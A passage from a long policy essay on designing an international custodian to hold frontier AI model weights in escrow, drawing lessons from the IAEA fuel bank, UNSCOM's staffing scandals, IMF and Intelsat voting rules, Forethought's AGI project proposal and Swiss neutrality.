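In April 2026, Gomes argued for a body with functions similar to the IAEA's to make open-weight models safer, partly through checks built into chips. Such a body would not need to hold the weights in escrow, since anyone can download them. Gomes's main argument is that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unmonitored models. This indirectly supports escrow, because a custodian could provide that alternative by running a closed model for countries that had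 lost access to it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a body closer to a supplier. Its "Frontier AI Collaborative" would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or acquires advanced models and spreads access to them. The partnership would need to hold or control at least some models, but its purpose would be to help countries that lack the technology, not specifically to protect existing customers against a cutoff.

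Most of these proposals respond to the danger of building AI, for which inspection is the natural remedy. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a different problem, but one agreement could address both, as at the IAEA's founding, when states accepted inspection in return for supply. A government with no frontier company of its own has little to gain from an inspectorate alone, but assured access might persuade it to join. However, a company might show inspectors less if their colleagues also held its weights for foreign governments.

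### How long an agency would take

The IAEA's bank opened 13 years after NTI's offer, even though the agency already existed, most of the money arrived early, and few governments were still opposing the plan at the end.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the money and winning the Board's approval | September 2006 to December 2010 | 4 years 3 months |
| Choosing a site and negotiating the host agreement | December 2010 to August 2015 | 4 years 8 months |
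| Bringing the host agreement into force | August 2015 to January 2017 | 1 year 5 months |
| Completing the store and receiving the first uranium | January 2017 to October 2019 | 2 years 9 months |

On that schedule, an escrow proposed during the June 2026 cutoff would open in July 2039. A weight agency could save some time because it would need neither a building for radioactive gas cylinders nor trains across Russia. But approval, the host agreement and its ratification took more than ten of the 13 years, and there is no obvious way to shorten those steps for AI. Nunn grew so impatient with the host negotiations that he complained in The New York Times in 2014.

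Governments can move faster when they want to. The IAEA came into existence in July 1957, less than four years after Eisenhower's speech, with the support of both superpowers. A dozen allies might agree on a short treaty in two or three years. They could begin sooner under a contract, with an existing institution as temporary custodian, and transfer the deposit to the new agency when the treaty took effect. The contract would have to give the agency a right to the weights from the start, because otherwise the depositor's government could refuse to license the transfer.

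### Contributions and pay

Most international agencies depend on annual contributions, which makes them vulnerable to their largest members. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and the WHO expected to cut nearly a quarter of its posts by the middle of the year. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of the year, and in January President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations. The IAEA was not among them, but the United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget. Late payment can do almost as much harm as withdrawal. Members owed the United Nations a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, and the United States owed most of it.

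The uranium bank has some protection because donors paid for many years in advance. If the United States left the IAEA, the agency would still own the uranium. A weight agency should also be funded this way, but its costs could be much higher. The emergency service for 50,000 simultaneous users described earlier would cost about $56 million a year for chips alone, which would exhaust a fund the size of the bank's $150 million in under three years. An agency that only kept encrypted weights or key shares could operate with a far smaller fund.

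Money paid in advance would not keep new models coming. If the United States left the escrow treaty, the agency might lose its largest contributor and most of its depositors on the same day. The treaty could at least require that existing deposits remain in escrow and available for release after a member leaves. The beneficiaries would then have several months to find another supplier before the models became outdated.

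The agency would also struggle to hire. The IAEA uses the United Nations pay scale, on which a senior specialist in Vienna takes home very roughly $150,000 a year. Frontier AI companies advertise salaries above $300,000 for experienced engineers. An engineer in California would take home a little under $200,000 of a $300,000 salary, but the companies also offer shares that can be worth more than the salary. The IAEA normally limits professional staff to about seven years. A similar limit would bring in people with recent experience, but an agency with twenty employees might regularly lose the only person who knew how to start an older model.

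A new treaty body could set its own pay, as the World Bank does. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is small beside the price of a data centre. An endowment of $250 million earning 4% a year would pay them indefinitely. Governments may find it awkward to pay an international engineer several times what they pay their own ministers. They could instead lend the agency engineers and keep paying them, as IAEA members already do with some specialists. The agency would get skilled people cheaply, but during a dispute some of them would be paid by one of the parties.

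## Independence of the custodian's staff: the UNSCOM case

An engineer whom a government lends to a custodian has two employers, who may disagree about whether to release the weights. The usual safeguard against this conflict is Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, which forbids UN staff to "seek or receive instructions from any Government". In return, member states promise not to try to influence the staff. A United Nations legal commentary treats the two duties as a pair.

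A custodian needs a slightly wider definition of independence, because an engineer who hopes to return to a well-paid job with the depositor could act in its interest without being told to. The custodian's staff are independent if they take orders only from the custodian and nobody outside it can reward or punish them for how they carry out those orders.

The independence of a custodian's staff is separate from the independence of the institution. SWIFT gave way over the Iranian banks in 2018, and that did not require disloyal employees. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, was instead vulnerable through its staff. According to the Washington Institute, it had its own money and wide freedom to decide how to work, but governments paid many of its staff.

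### Experts on loan

Lending an official to an international body is called secondment. The United Nations' *Secondment from government service* sets out the UN's strict usage, in which the UN pays the official, who keeps the right to return to a government job. If the government keeps paying, the UN calls the expert "gratis personnel", but accounts of UNSCOM call this arrangement "secondment" too.

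In 1997 the UN had 442 experts on loan from governments, free of charge. The Netherlands, speaking for the European Union, defended the use of most of them (United Nations, 1997). It argued that prosecutors at the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia could not have achieved what they had without these experts. Developing countries, which could less easily afford to lend people, wanted the practice to end. One delegate complained that UN managers gave a different total for these staff each time anyone asked, according to the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*. The General Assembly told the UN to replace most of the loaned experts by the end of February 1999.

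The United Nations' *Gratis personnel type II* still allows governments, as an exception, to lend experts temporarily for "very specialized functions" when the organisation lacks the skill. Starting up a frontier model in an emergency would fit that description well.

### Why UNSCOM borrowed its experts

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until it had disarmed, so it was widely expected to declare its weapons quickly. Instead it hid much of what it had, including its biological weapons programme, which it admitted only in 1995.

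Searching for hidden weapons took skills that the UN did not have. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who became one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors, gave the example of aerial photographs in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*. American U-2 aircraft photographed Iraq for the inspectors, but the UN employed nobody who could interpret the pictures, so UNSCOM borrowed interpreters from intelligence services. Ritter insisted that they answered only to UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus. Sixteen countries lent staff, and the Pentagon paid Ritter's salary.

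The lending governments could also withhold their help. When American analysts refused to spend weeks going through the film with him, Ritter took it to Israel, with written permission from Washington. He believed UNSCOM would have run out of leads by the end of 1995 without the Israelis. Israel's help made UNSCOM less dependent on the Americans, but Ritter said it also led the FBI to investigate him for espionage.

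### The eavesdropping reports

UNSCOM eventually began listening to the radio traffic of Iraq's security services. Because the same services guarded both the weapons and Saddam Hussein, anyone who listened for information about the weapons would also learn how to find him, and no staffing rule could have prevented that.

On 6 January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about those services, and that the information had helped it choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* summarises the reports and the response. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed listening equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the material about weapons and kept the rest. Officials said that Iraq alone was to blame, because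 it had the same people guard both.

Ritter, who had resigned in August 1998, said that UN inspectors had originally run the eavesdropping themselves. In his account, reproduced by the Global Policy Forum, the United States took it over in April 1998 with the approval of Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus. By July the system was largely automatic and Americans could listen remotely. In an interview published as *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic 1999), Butler said he had reduced UNSCOM's use of national intelligence in 1998 to protect its reputation. Both accounts could be true if Butler approved fewer operations but had less control over the most important one.

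In February, the press obtained proofs of Ritter's book. According to *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999), Ritter wrote that the CIA had helped plan inspections since 1992 and that nine of its paramilitary officers had joined an inspection in June 1996. Iraqi dissidents attempted a coup that month, and some of the plotters belonged to units the inspection team was trying to inspect. Ritter suspected a connection but admitted he had no proof.

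The most serious allegation came on 2 March. The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications. As Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out, this differed from the operation that Washington had acknowledged, because UNSCOM did not know about it and it had nothing to do with banned weapons. A White House spokesman would not discuss the charge that UNSCOM had been in the dark. He said that everything the United States did was meant to support the inspectors and that it had used none of the intelligence gathered for them to try to overthrow the regime, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

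Butler dismissed much of what Ritter said as invention, but he thought someone had "credibly argued" that the Americans had added an extra circuit. He could not say whether this was true, because he could not know what people had done behind his back. But he was certain that members of his staff had leaked reports to their own governments, and said he did not mean Americans.

The evidence therefore supports part of the story. The US government admitted that it took part in the joint eavesdropping, kept some of the results, and supplied CIA specialists for the inspection teams. Butler's statement about leaks is credible because it embarrassed his own organisation. The claim about hidden antennas comes mainly from unnamed officials, and the link to the coup is speculation.

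Ritter's account of his own conduct may be the most useful evidence for a custodian. He came across what looked like an American intelligence operation under UNSCOM's cover, which he thought Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, had not approved. He took it to Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head and most senior American. By Ritter's account, Duelfer told him to stop digging or he would have trouble with the FBI. Ritter wrote Duelfer a memo. Although he was one of UNSCOM's most committed inspectors, he never told Ekéus about the possible abuse, because he was "American, above all else".

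### UNSCOM's successor

Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998, and the last inspectors left on 16 December, just before the bombing. The first spying report came three weeks later, so the reports did not drive the inspectors out. In Frontline's *Who Killed UNSCOM?*, David Kay, a former chief nuclear inspector, blamed UNSCOM's end mainly on Iraq and the split in the Security Council. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. In December 1999 the Council voted 11 to none to replace it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstaining.

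The new staffing rules followed the advice of a panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador, set out in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999). Under the plan in United Nations (2000), the UN would pay nearly all the staff, who would be subject to Article 100. Even short-term specialists would get UN contracts, and governments could lend experts free of charge only in special cases that the chairman approved. Intelligence would pass only from governments to UNMOVIC, through the chairman and a single office. Governments could tell UNMOVIC where to look, but UNMOVIC would not collect information for them.

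Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who ran UNMOVIC, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's investigation of the Iraq war, that he had applied the last rule with some flexibility. Inspectors probably told a government whether its tip had been right. That seems reasonable, since a government needs this feedback to improve its tips. Blix also stopped using the American base in Bahrain where UNSCOM's teams had been briefed before inspections and debriefed afterwards.

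UNMOVIC's staff were more independent than UNSCOM's, but the institution itself was less independent. The Washington Institute notes that the Council gave itself a much larger role in managing UNMOVIC, and that some members pressed Blix to keep out experienced arms control specialists in order to placate Iraq.

Critics said the new rules sacrificed expertise. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. When inspections resumed in November 2002, three quarters of the roughly 270 inspectors had never worked in Iraq, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. One veteran said he had needed five or six visits to begin to understand the weapons programmes. Ekéus complained that the Council had dissolved what was arguably the most successful inspection regime in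 the history of disarmament (Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*).

The criticism is fair, but UNSCOM's experts would have dispersed during the four years without inspections under any staffing rules. The lack of experience also did not lead to worse conclusions. UNMOVIC reported no stockpiles of banned weapons, and none existed, while the governments with the most experienced analysts were confident that Iraq had them. A former IAEA inspector argues in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that Washington and London had good information from the inspectors and ignored it.

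UN contracts also can't change how inspectors think. Jonathan Tucker, an inspector in 1995, told the Christian Science Monitor that French and Russian colleagues tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt, while Americans and Britons were more suspicious. They didn't need orders to do so. Paying inspectors an international salary doesn't prevent spying either. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, told Frontline that two IAEA inspectors had secretly reported to Baghdad. Hamza was not always a reliable witness, but Blix, who led the IAEA for most of that period, said only that the agency would not have tolerated such double roles if it had known of them.

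### Dismissing the head of the OPCW

A government that can't give an official orders may still be able to get them dismissed. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its members unanimously reappointed him in 2000 for a term ending in 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have meant new inspections while the United States was considering war.

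In April 2002 a special conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In July 2003 the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that officials could not be independent if member states could remove them at will. Bustani received his lost salary and €50,000 in damages, but he did not get his job back.

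A remedy that arrives 15 months later is almost worthless to a custodian, because the weights in dispute would be obsolete by then. The custodian's charter should allow dismissal only for defined misconduct, after an independent panel has found that it occurred. If the head rules on releases, the head's dismissal should not take effect while a claim is pending, unless the panel finds that the head has been bribed or threatened.

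### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, of bias and of giving Israel a pretext, and some alleged that the agency had passed secrets to Israel. Grossi replied that his report had contained little new information, that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, and that nobody could have used the report as a reason for war. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July, and the inspectors left two days later.

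Iran accused the agency of colluding with Israel without publicly proving it. The agency could not rule out that someone on its staff had once passed information on, and after UNSCOM the charge did not sound absurd. A depositor's government that wanted to stop the refreshes could likewise claim that someone on the custodian's staff was leaking. The custodian could answer this better if each party could inspect a tamper-evident log of who had entered the vault and what they had done there.

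### Staffing a weight custodian

Most people who have run a frontier model for millions of users work for a few companies in the United States and China. An American depositor would hardly accept engineers from a Chinese laboratory, so the custodian would have to recruit from the depositor or its American rivals. Former employees of the depositor may still own its shares, and recruits from a rival might take the depositor's secrets back to that rival. American citizens also remain subject to American law wherever they work. If the US government imposed sanctions on the custodian, its American engineers, however loyal, would have to stop working or risk prosecution.

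The shortage is less severe than it looks, because the skills needed to run a model are less rare than those needed to train one. Engineers in many countries already run large open-weight models. A custodian could hire some of them and have them practise on such models every day. It would then need the depositor's help only with the features unique to the deposited model.

A two-person rule, under which nobody enters the vault alone, stops a single thief but is less effective against a government that has recruited several people. Suppose four of the custodian's twenty engineers secretly work for the same state. If the custodian picks two engineers at random each time it opens the vault, the chance that both are disloyal is 4/20 × 3/19, or about 3%. Over twelve monthly refreshes, the chance of this happening at least once is 32%. Requiring three people reduces that chance to 4%, but then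 any one of the three can hold up a release by not showing up. The rule also can't stop anyone from telling a government when the next delivery is due.

Mixing nationalities helps only if the custodian does it for each task. UNSCOM employed Americans, Russians, Germans and Britons, but if The Washington Post was right, Americans alone installed and maintained the equipment with the hidden antennas. A weight custodian would face a similar risk whenever the depositor's engineers brought new software into the vault. Someone from another country who can read the code should examine it, since a witness who doesn't understand it offers little protection.

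Career contracts free staff from worrying about their next job, and the higher pay discussed earlier would make such contracts easier to offer. But an engineer who spends fifteen years in a vault will fall behind the field. Long contracts suit the people who judge claims and guard keys, while engineers could serve for three or four years.

Those engineers will need another job afterwards, and the depositor is an obvious employer. The custodian could prohibit them from working for the depositor, its government or a beneficiary for two years after they leave. Few would accept that without compensation. If five of the twenty engineers left each year and each received two years' salary at $500,000 a year, the restriction would cost $5 million a year, half the engineers' payroll. The custodian should pay in instalments and stop paying anyone who breaks the agreement, because courts in California,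 where many of the companies are based, generally refuse to enforce promises not to work for a competitor.

The most effective remedy is to keep usable keys and readable weights away from the engineers. They can maintain the machines without either if outside holders keep the key shares and the model runs only in protected hardware. The custodian can choose the share holders purely for their independence, for example retired judges in several countries. Because theft would be much less likely, the custodian could even accept engineers on loan, as UNSCOM did.

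This design still leaves the custodian dependent on whoever approves the software, and it does little to prevent a wrongful refusal. An engineer who can't read the weights can still fail to start the model and claim that a cable is faulty. The custodian should therefore have two teams, each able to start the model without the other. If any staff are on loan, the two teams should have different employers.

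## Legitimacy and voting power in a custodian body

Even a custodian with loyal engineers needs someone to decide whether a claim is valid. Each decision will go against either the depositor's government, if the weights are released, or the beneficiary, if release is refused. Legitimacy requires the losing side to comply and stay in the arrangement, even if it disagrees with the decision.

States accept a custodian's authority for four main reasons. The first is consent, since a state that ratified the treaty and is free to leave can hardly deny that authority. The second is representation, meaning that people answerable to the state took part in the decision. The third is fair procedure, which requires the custodian to fix its rules in advance, hear both sides and give reasons. The fourth is performance, a record of handling earlier claims well. A new custodian has no such record and may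 not acquire one for years. The uranium bank in Kazakhstan, for example, still has none because nobody has asked it for fuel.

Governments argue most about representation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), experts have long held that bodies like the International Monetary Fund (IMF) need fair representation to be legitimate and must be legitimate to be effective.

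### Seats, votes and vetoes

A seat on a board gives a state the right to attend and speak, and usually but not always the right to vote. In 1962 Ghana and Tunisia joined the IAEA's Board of Governors with every right except a vote, after members had repeatedly failed to elect an African country. Some governors called this "second-class membership", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of disputes over the Board's composition.

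A veto lets one party block a decision however many others support it. A blocking minority is a group that can do the same by voting together. If a decision needs a share q of all votes, any group with more than 1 − q can block it. Under a two-thirds rule that means more than a third of the votes, and under an 85% rule, more than 15%. A single member with that share has a veto even if the treaty doesn't provide for one.

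| Body | Who votes | Usual and special majorities | Who can block alone | Whom the rule suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 35 states, one vote each | Simple majority; two thirds for the budget | Nobody | Advanced nuclear states, which keep their seats, and well-organised regions |
| IMF | All members, weighted by financial contribution | Simple majority; 70% or 85% for listed decisions | The United States, on 85% decisions | The largest contributor |
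| Board of the Bank for International Settlements | Up to 18 directors, mostly central bank governors | Simple majority | Nobody | The six countries with permanent seats |
| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | Members, weighted by use of the system | US votes plus 12.5% for important decisions | The United States | The leading supplier and, to a lesser extent, its allies |

The IAEA Statute sets out two ways to fill the 35 seats on the agency's Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member of any region that has none among the ten. All member states then elect another 22 by region. If everyone on the Board votes, 18 votes carry a decision, so the United States can be outvoted. The Board also decides how to use any nuclear material that a member hands to the agency, and the donor can't pick the project. A similar rule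 in a weight escrow would appeal to beneficiaries but not to depositors.

Suppliers wanted more representation from the start. In the 1956 negotiations, Belgium, then a major uranium producer, claimed it for producers "as a right". India warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Around 1969 the United States itself remarked that the designated seats amounted to "11 de facto permanent members". By 1977 Africa had 23% of the agency's members (25 of 109) but only 15% of the seats.

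IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but the change is still not in force because two thirds of all members must first accept it (IAEA, *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*). VCDNP (2026), the Vienna research centre that published Mayhew's study, also counts 12 members that can't get a seat because they belong to no regional group. The founders of a custodian should expect their first voting rule to last for decades, even if they mean it to be temporary.

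At the IMF, votes follow quotas, the sums that members commit to the fund. According to IMF (2016), setting the fund's interest charges takes 70% of all votes, while changing quotas or selling gold takes 85%. Amending the founding treaty takes 85% of the votes and three fifths of the members, so a few rich countries can't rewrite it alone. The United States has about 16% of the votes, just enough to veto decisions that need 85%. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US has let its share fall to make room for new members while protecting that veto.

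The IMF's 85% threshold is a share of all votes, so a member with more than 15% can block a decision by not voting. The IMF agreed in December 2023 to raise quotas by 50%. In April 2026 the increase still needed approval from the US Congress, although the current Treasury Secretary and his predecessor both supported it, according to a Reuters report by Lawder and Shalal. Congress did not approve the previous reform, agreed in 2010, until December 2015. If a custodian needed 85% of all votes to release weights, a depositor's government with 16% could likewise block the release by not responding.

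The rule has also led members to turn to other institutions. China produced 17.7% of world output in 2024 and would have a veto too if its votes matched its economy, but it has only the third-largest voting share, after the United States and Japan. The Congressional Research Service reports that discontent with this is widely seen as one reason China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds 26.4% of the votes. Beneficiaries that felt powerless in an escrow could likewise fund their own models.

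The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reserves six board seats for the heads of the American, Belgian, British, French, German and Italian central banks. These six may jointly appoint one more director, and other central banks may fill up to eleven seats. Until 2019, the rules let each of the six appoint a compatriot (BIS, 2017), which gave their countries a majority of 12 of the 21 seats. They now have at most seven of 18. A weight custodian with such a board would reassure governments whose central banks already work closely together. It would be less reassuring to a country like Chile, which might win an elected seat but could not count on keeping it.

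The United States, the dominant supplier, accepted limits on its voting power in Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that votes depended on use, which negotiators first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States needed some European support. On budgets, contracts, launches and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

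The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it wanted allies to join quickly because it hoped for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The Europeans accepted the terms because they could not yet build a rival and the agreement was temporary. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. Intelsat reached every continent within five years, which probably won it more acceptance than its voting rules did. However, no important decision could pass against American wishes during the first nine years, and an escrow has to work even when its most powerful member opposes a decision.

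### Forethought's proposal

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to AI. It proposes a joint government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would own its models. Its stated aim would be to make advanced AI benefit everyone while preventing destructive uses, and Forethought also wants to keep any one country from controlling the most powerful systems. The project would store model weights for several governments and vote on releasing them, though it would not be an escrow for customers who had lost access.

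The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

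Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including the release of weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If all the equity carries votes, the other holders would have 48%, so the United States could block any major decision but not make one alone. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds required.

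But companies and individuals get no votes with their equity. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77 points would vote, and the United States alone would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It would reach two thirds as soon as companies and individuals held 22 points. It could also have more than two thirds on the project's first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23%, unless the treaty gives someone the votes attached to unsold shares.

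In that case, the second condition, agreement from six of the nine founders, would be the only check on American power. This condition appears in Forethought's summary of the voting rules but not in the appended draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight, since Forethought describes the draft as a concrete sketch that is bound to be wrong in places. Still, the treaty as drafted would let the United States decide alone whether to release a model.

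Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (annotated version) concedes that these shares under-represent most of humanity. It argues that the project needs the United States, which would not accept a smaller share. Judged by the four sources of legitimacy, the founders would have consented and the procedure might be fair, but countries such as India or Brazil would have almost no part in decisions that affected them.

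### When the board and the key holders disagree

Forethought would also encrypt the weights and divide the key among the nine founders, using a method like Shamir's secret sharing, so that any six could decrypt them. Since all founders count equally for decryption, six allies could decrypt the weights without the United States.

The voting rule and the key rule therefore give power to different groups. Suppose the 15% is divided equally among the eight smaller founders. Six of these US allies would have about 11% of the votes, far too few to approve a release, but enough key shares to carry one out. The United States might have two thirds of the votes on the first day, which is enough to approve a release under the draft treaty, but it would have only one of the nine key shares and couldn't carry out the release alone.

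If the two rules conflict, the key rule prevails in practice. A board can order the key holders to act and punish them if they refuse, but it can't decrypt anything without their shares. If six holders decrypt the weights against the board's wishes, no later vote can undo that. The holders would need a copy of the encrypted file, but they could probably get one because half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States.

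Forethought adds a third rule that could conflict with both. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one founder could use a switch, each founder, including the United States, would have a veto over running the model. Forethought intends the switches to protect against an American takeover, and doubts that the United States would agree to them. Its alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

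A custodian's designers can find such conflicts before signing anything by listing every group that may approve a release and every group that can decrypt the weights. Any group that appears on only one list is likely to cause trouble. To make the lists match, the designers can give some holders more than one key share. With 100 shares, 52 of them American, and a threshold of 67, neither the United States nor the other holders together could decrypt the weights alone. To add the founders' condition, the designers could encrypt the weights twice, with one key split according to voting power and the other split equally among the founders.

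Matching the rules in this way would make Forethought's proposal consistent but useless as insurance against an American cutoff. Beneficiaries would gain more if the designers kept the six-of-nine key rule and changed the voting rule to fit it. The treaty would then expressly allow six founders to release the weights after a cutoff. Without that provision, the allies would have to break the treaty to get the protection they joined for, and a key holder in Ottawa might reasonably refuse to take part.

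### One request before three boards

Suppose Washington orders American companies to cut off Sweden's access to a model, citing a dangerous flaw in it. Sweden files a claim. The contract covers cutoffs but excludes genuine safety recalls, and at first nobody outside the US government knows which this is. The custodian's board has twelve members, four from depositors' countries and eight from beneficiary states.

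If each depositor's government has a veto, the American member uses it whether the flaw is real or a pretext. Refusal is right only if the flaw is real, and Sweden cannot tell from the vote whether it is. Sweden could have predicted this before joining, so it would probably not have paid much for its claim.

If seven votes are enough, the eight beneficiaries can approve the release without any depositor. They have a reason to be generous, because each may be the next to file a claim. Sweden then gets the model if the order is a pretext, but it may also get the model if the flaw is real and the model is dangerous. The United States needs to persuade or frighten only two of the eight to leave six votes, one short of the number required, and SWIFT's treatment of the Iranian banks in 2018 suggests it might succeed.

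The third board needs nine votes, so all eight beneficiaries together still need one depositor. If Americans hold all four depositor seats, the US government can still veto a claim, because all four must obey it. The rule becomes useful when depositors answer to different governments. Suppose companies in France, Canada and South Korea also deposit models, and each of their governments has an independent 50% chance of supporting a valid claim. The probability that at least one of the three supports it is 87.5%. If one beneficiary does not support Sweden's claim, at least two of the three governments must, and the probability falls to 50%.

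These governments would be better judges than either side alone. They would want to avoid careless releases because they have their own deposits to protect, and careless refusals because they buy American models. But for now the most capable models come overwhelmingly from American companies, and it might be hard to find three other depositors whose models are worth escrowing. A beneficiary should check who would fill the depositors' seats before relying on the voting rule.

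### The veto dilemma

There is a simple argument that no voting rule can work:

1. A depositor's government will license a deposit only if it can stop any release it opposes.
2. Beneficiaries mainly need protection against cutoffs by that same government, which will oppose a release.
3. A government that can stop a release it opposes will do so.

If the first premise is true, no one will deposit weights without a veto. If the other two are true, the veto makes the guarantee worthless when a beneficiary needs it.

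The second premise is true of the June order but not of every loss of access. A company might go bankrupt, withdraw from a country for commercial reasons, or lose service for a month to sabotage. The company's home government might then welcome the custodian supplying allies from the escrow. A custodian limited to such cases would have some value, but few governments would seek a treaty to create one.

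The third premise depends partly on how easy the veto is to use. The IMF's quota reforms stalled because American legislators could block them by doing nothing. A contract could require the president to sign each veto within 48 hours and give reasons, and could treat silence as consent. One department issued the June order without review by other agencies, so this requirement might have led someone to ask whether the order was wise. The requirement would not restrain a president who had personally decided on the cutoff.

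The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which neither the IAEA nor Intelsat refutes. Suppliers joined the IAEA even though its Statute let the Board decide by majority how to use their material, but they then handed over very little uranium for half a century. In Intelsat, the United States gave up the power to act alone, which is a much smaller concession than giving up the power to block.

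A government might accept a veto over the rules instead of a veto over each claim. The United States would help write the conditions for release and could refuse to sign until they satisfied it. An independent panel would then apply them without a vote. The uranium bank works much like this, with the Board setting the conditions and the Director General applying them. The depositor's government would also keep control over future deposits, because it could stop licensing new models.

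Governments sometimes accept binding rulings without a veto, but they can recover one by other means. The United States accepted the World Trade Organization's appeals body, then objected to its rulings and blocked the appointment of new members. By December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. The custodian's treaty should let panel members stay in office until their successors arrive, so that nobody can shut down the panel by blocking appointments.

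Another compromise is a veto that expires. Intelsat weakened the Europeans' blocking power after 60 days, and a custodian could do the same to a depositor's veto. The length would matter a great deal. A three-week veto would have outlasted the 18-day June cutoff. With a one-week veto, the EU would have had the model for the last 11 days, and the company would have had seven days to show that the flaw was real, about half the time the testing took.

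The boldest reply is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the custodian releases the weights after a fixed delay unless a supermajority votes to stop it. On the board of twelve, with two thirds needed to stop a release, the four depositors would have to persuade four beneficiaries. They could probably do so if the model were dangerous, since those states might be among its victims, but probably not if the order were a pretext. However, any five members could force a release, and the board might need more than a few days to understand a technical dispute. A depositor's government that insists on the first premise would also reject this rule.

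The default would be easier to accept if it provided temporary service instead of a copy of the weights. The custodian would start running the model for Sweden on its own machines, and the board could still stop it when better evidence arrived. A mistaken default would then expose the depositor to some days of unauthorised use rather than permanent loss of control. Even those days could be serious if the model were good at writing cyberattacks, so the custodian would need working safeguards from the first hour.

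Writing the default into the treaty would not be enough, because if starting the model takes six key holders and they do nothing, the model stays off. The designers would have to put the key in protected hardware that starts the service when the delay ends unless it receives a stop order signed by enough board members. An attacker might then cut the communications so that no stop order could arrive. The hardware could require a daily signal showing that the line is open, but then a government could keep the service from starting by cutting the line.

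## Neutrality of the host state: the case of Switzerland

A custodian's board can vote to release a model, but the police of the country where the custodian keeps its keys can stop anyone from using them. A neutral host ought to leave the custodian alone. Switzerland is the obvious candidate, but a country can be neutral in one sense and not in others.

### Neutrality in law, in policy and in reputation

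Neutrality is a legal status that applies in wartime, and two of the Hague Conventions of 1907 set out most of its duties. A neutral state must stay out of a war between other states and keep the belligerents' troops and supply convoys off its territory. It must not itself supply war material to either side. It may let private firms sell arms to a belligerent or carry a belligerent's telegrams, but if it restricts such dealings, Article 9 of the convention on land war requires it to apply the restrictions equally to both sides.

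These duties would be irrelevant to most cutoffs. The United States and the EU were not at war in June 2026, so Switzerland could have allowed or blocked a release to the EU without breaching the law of neutrality.

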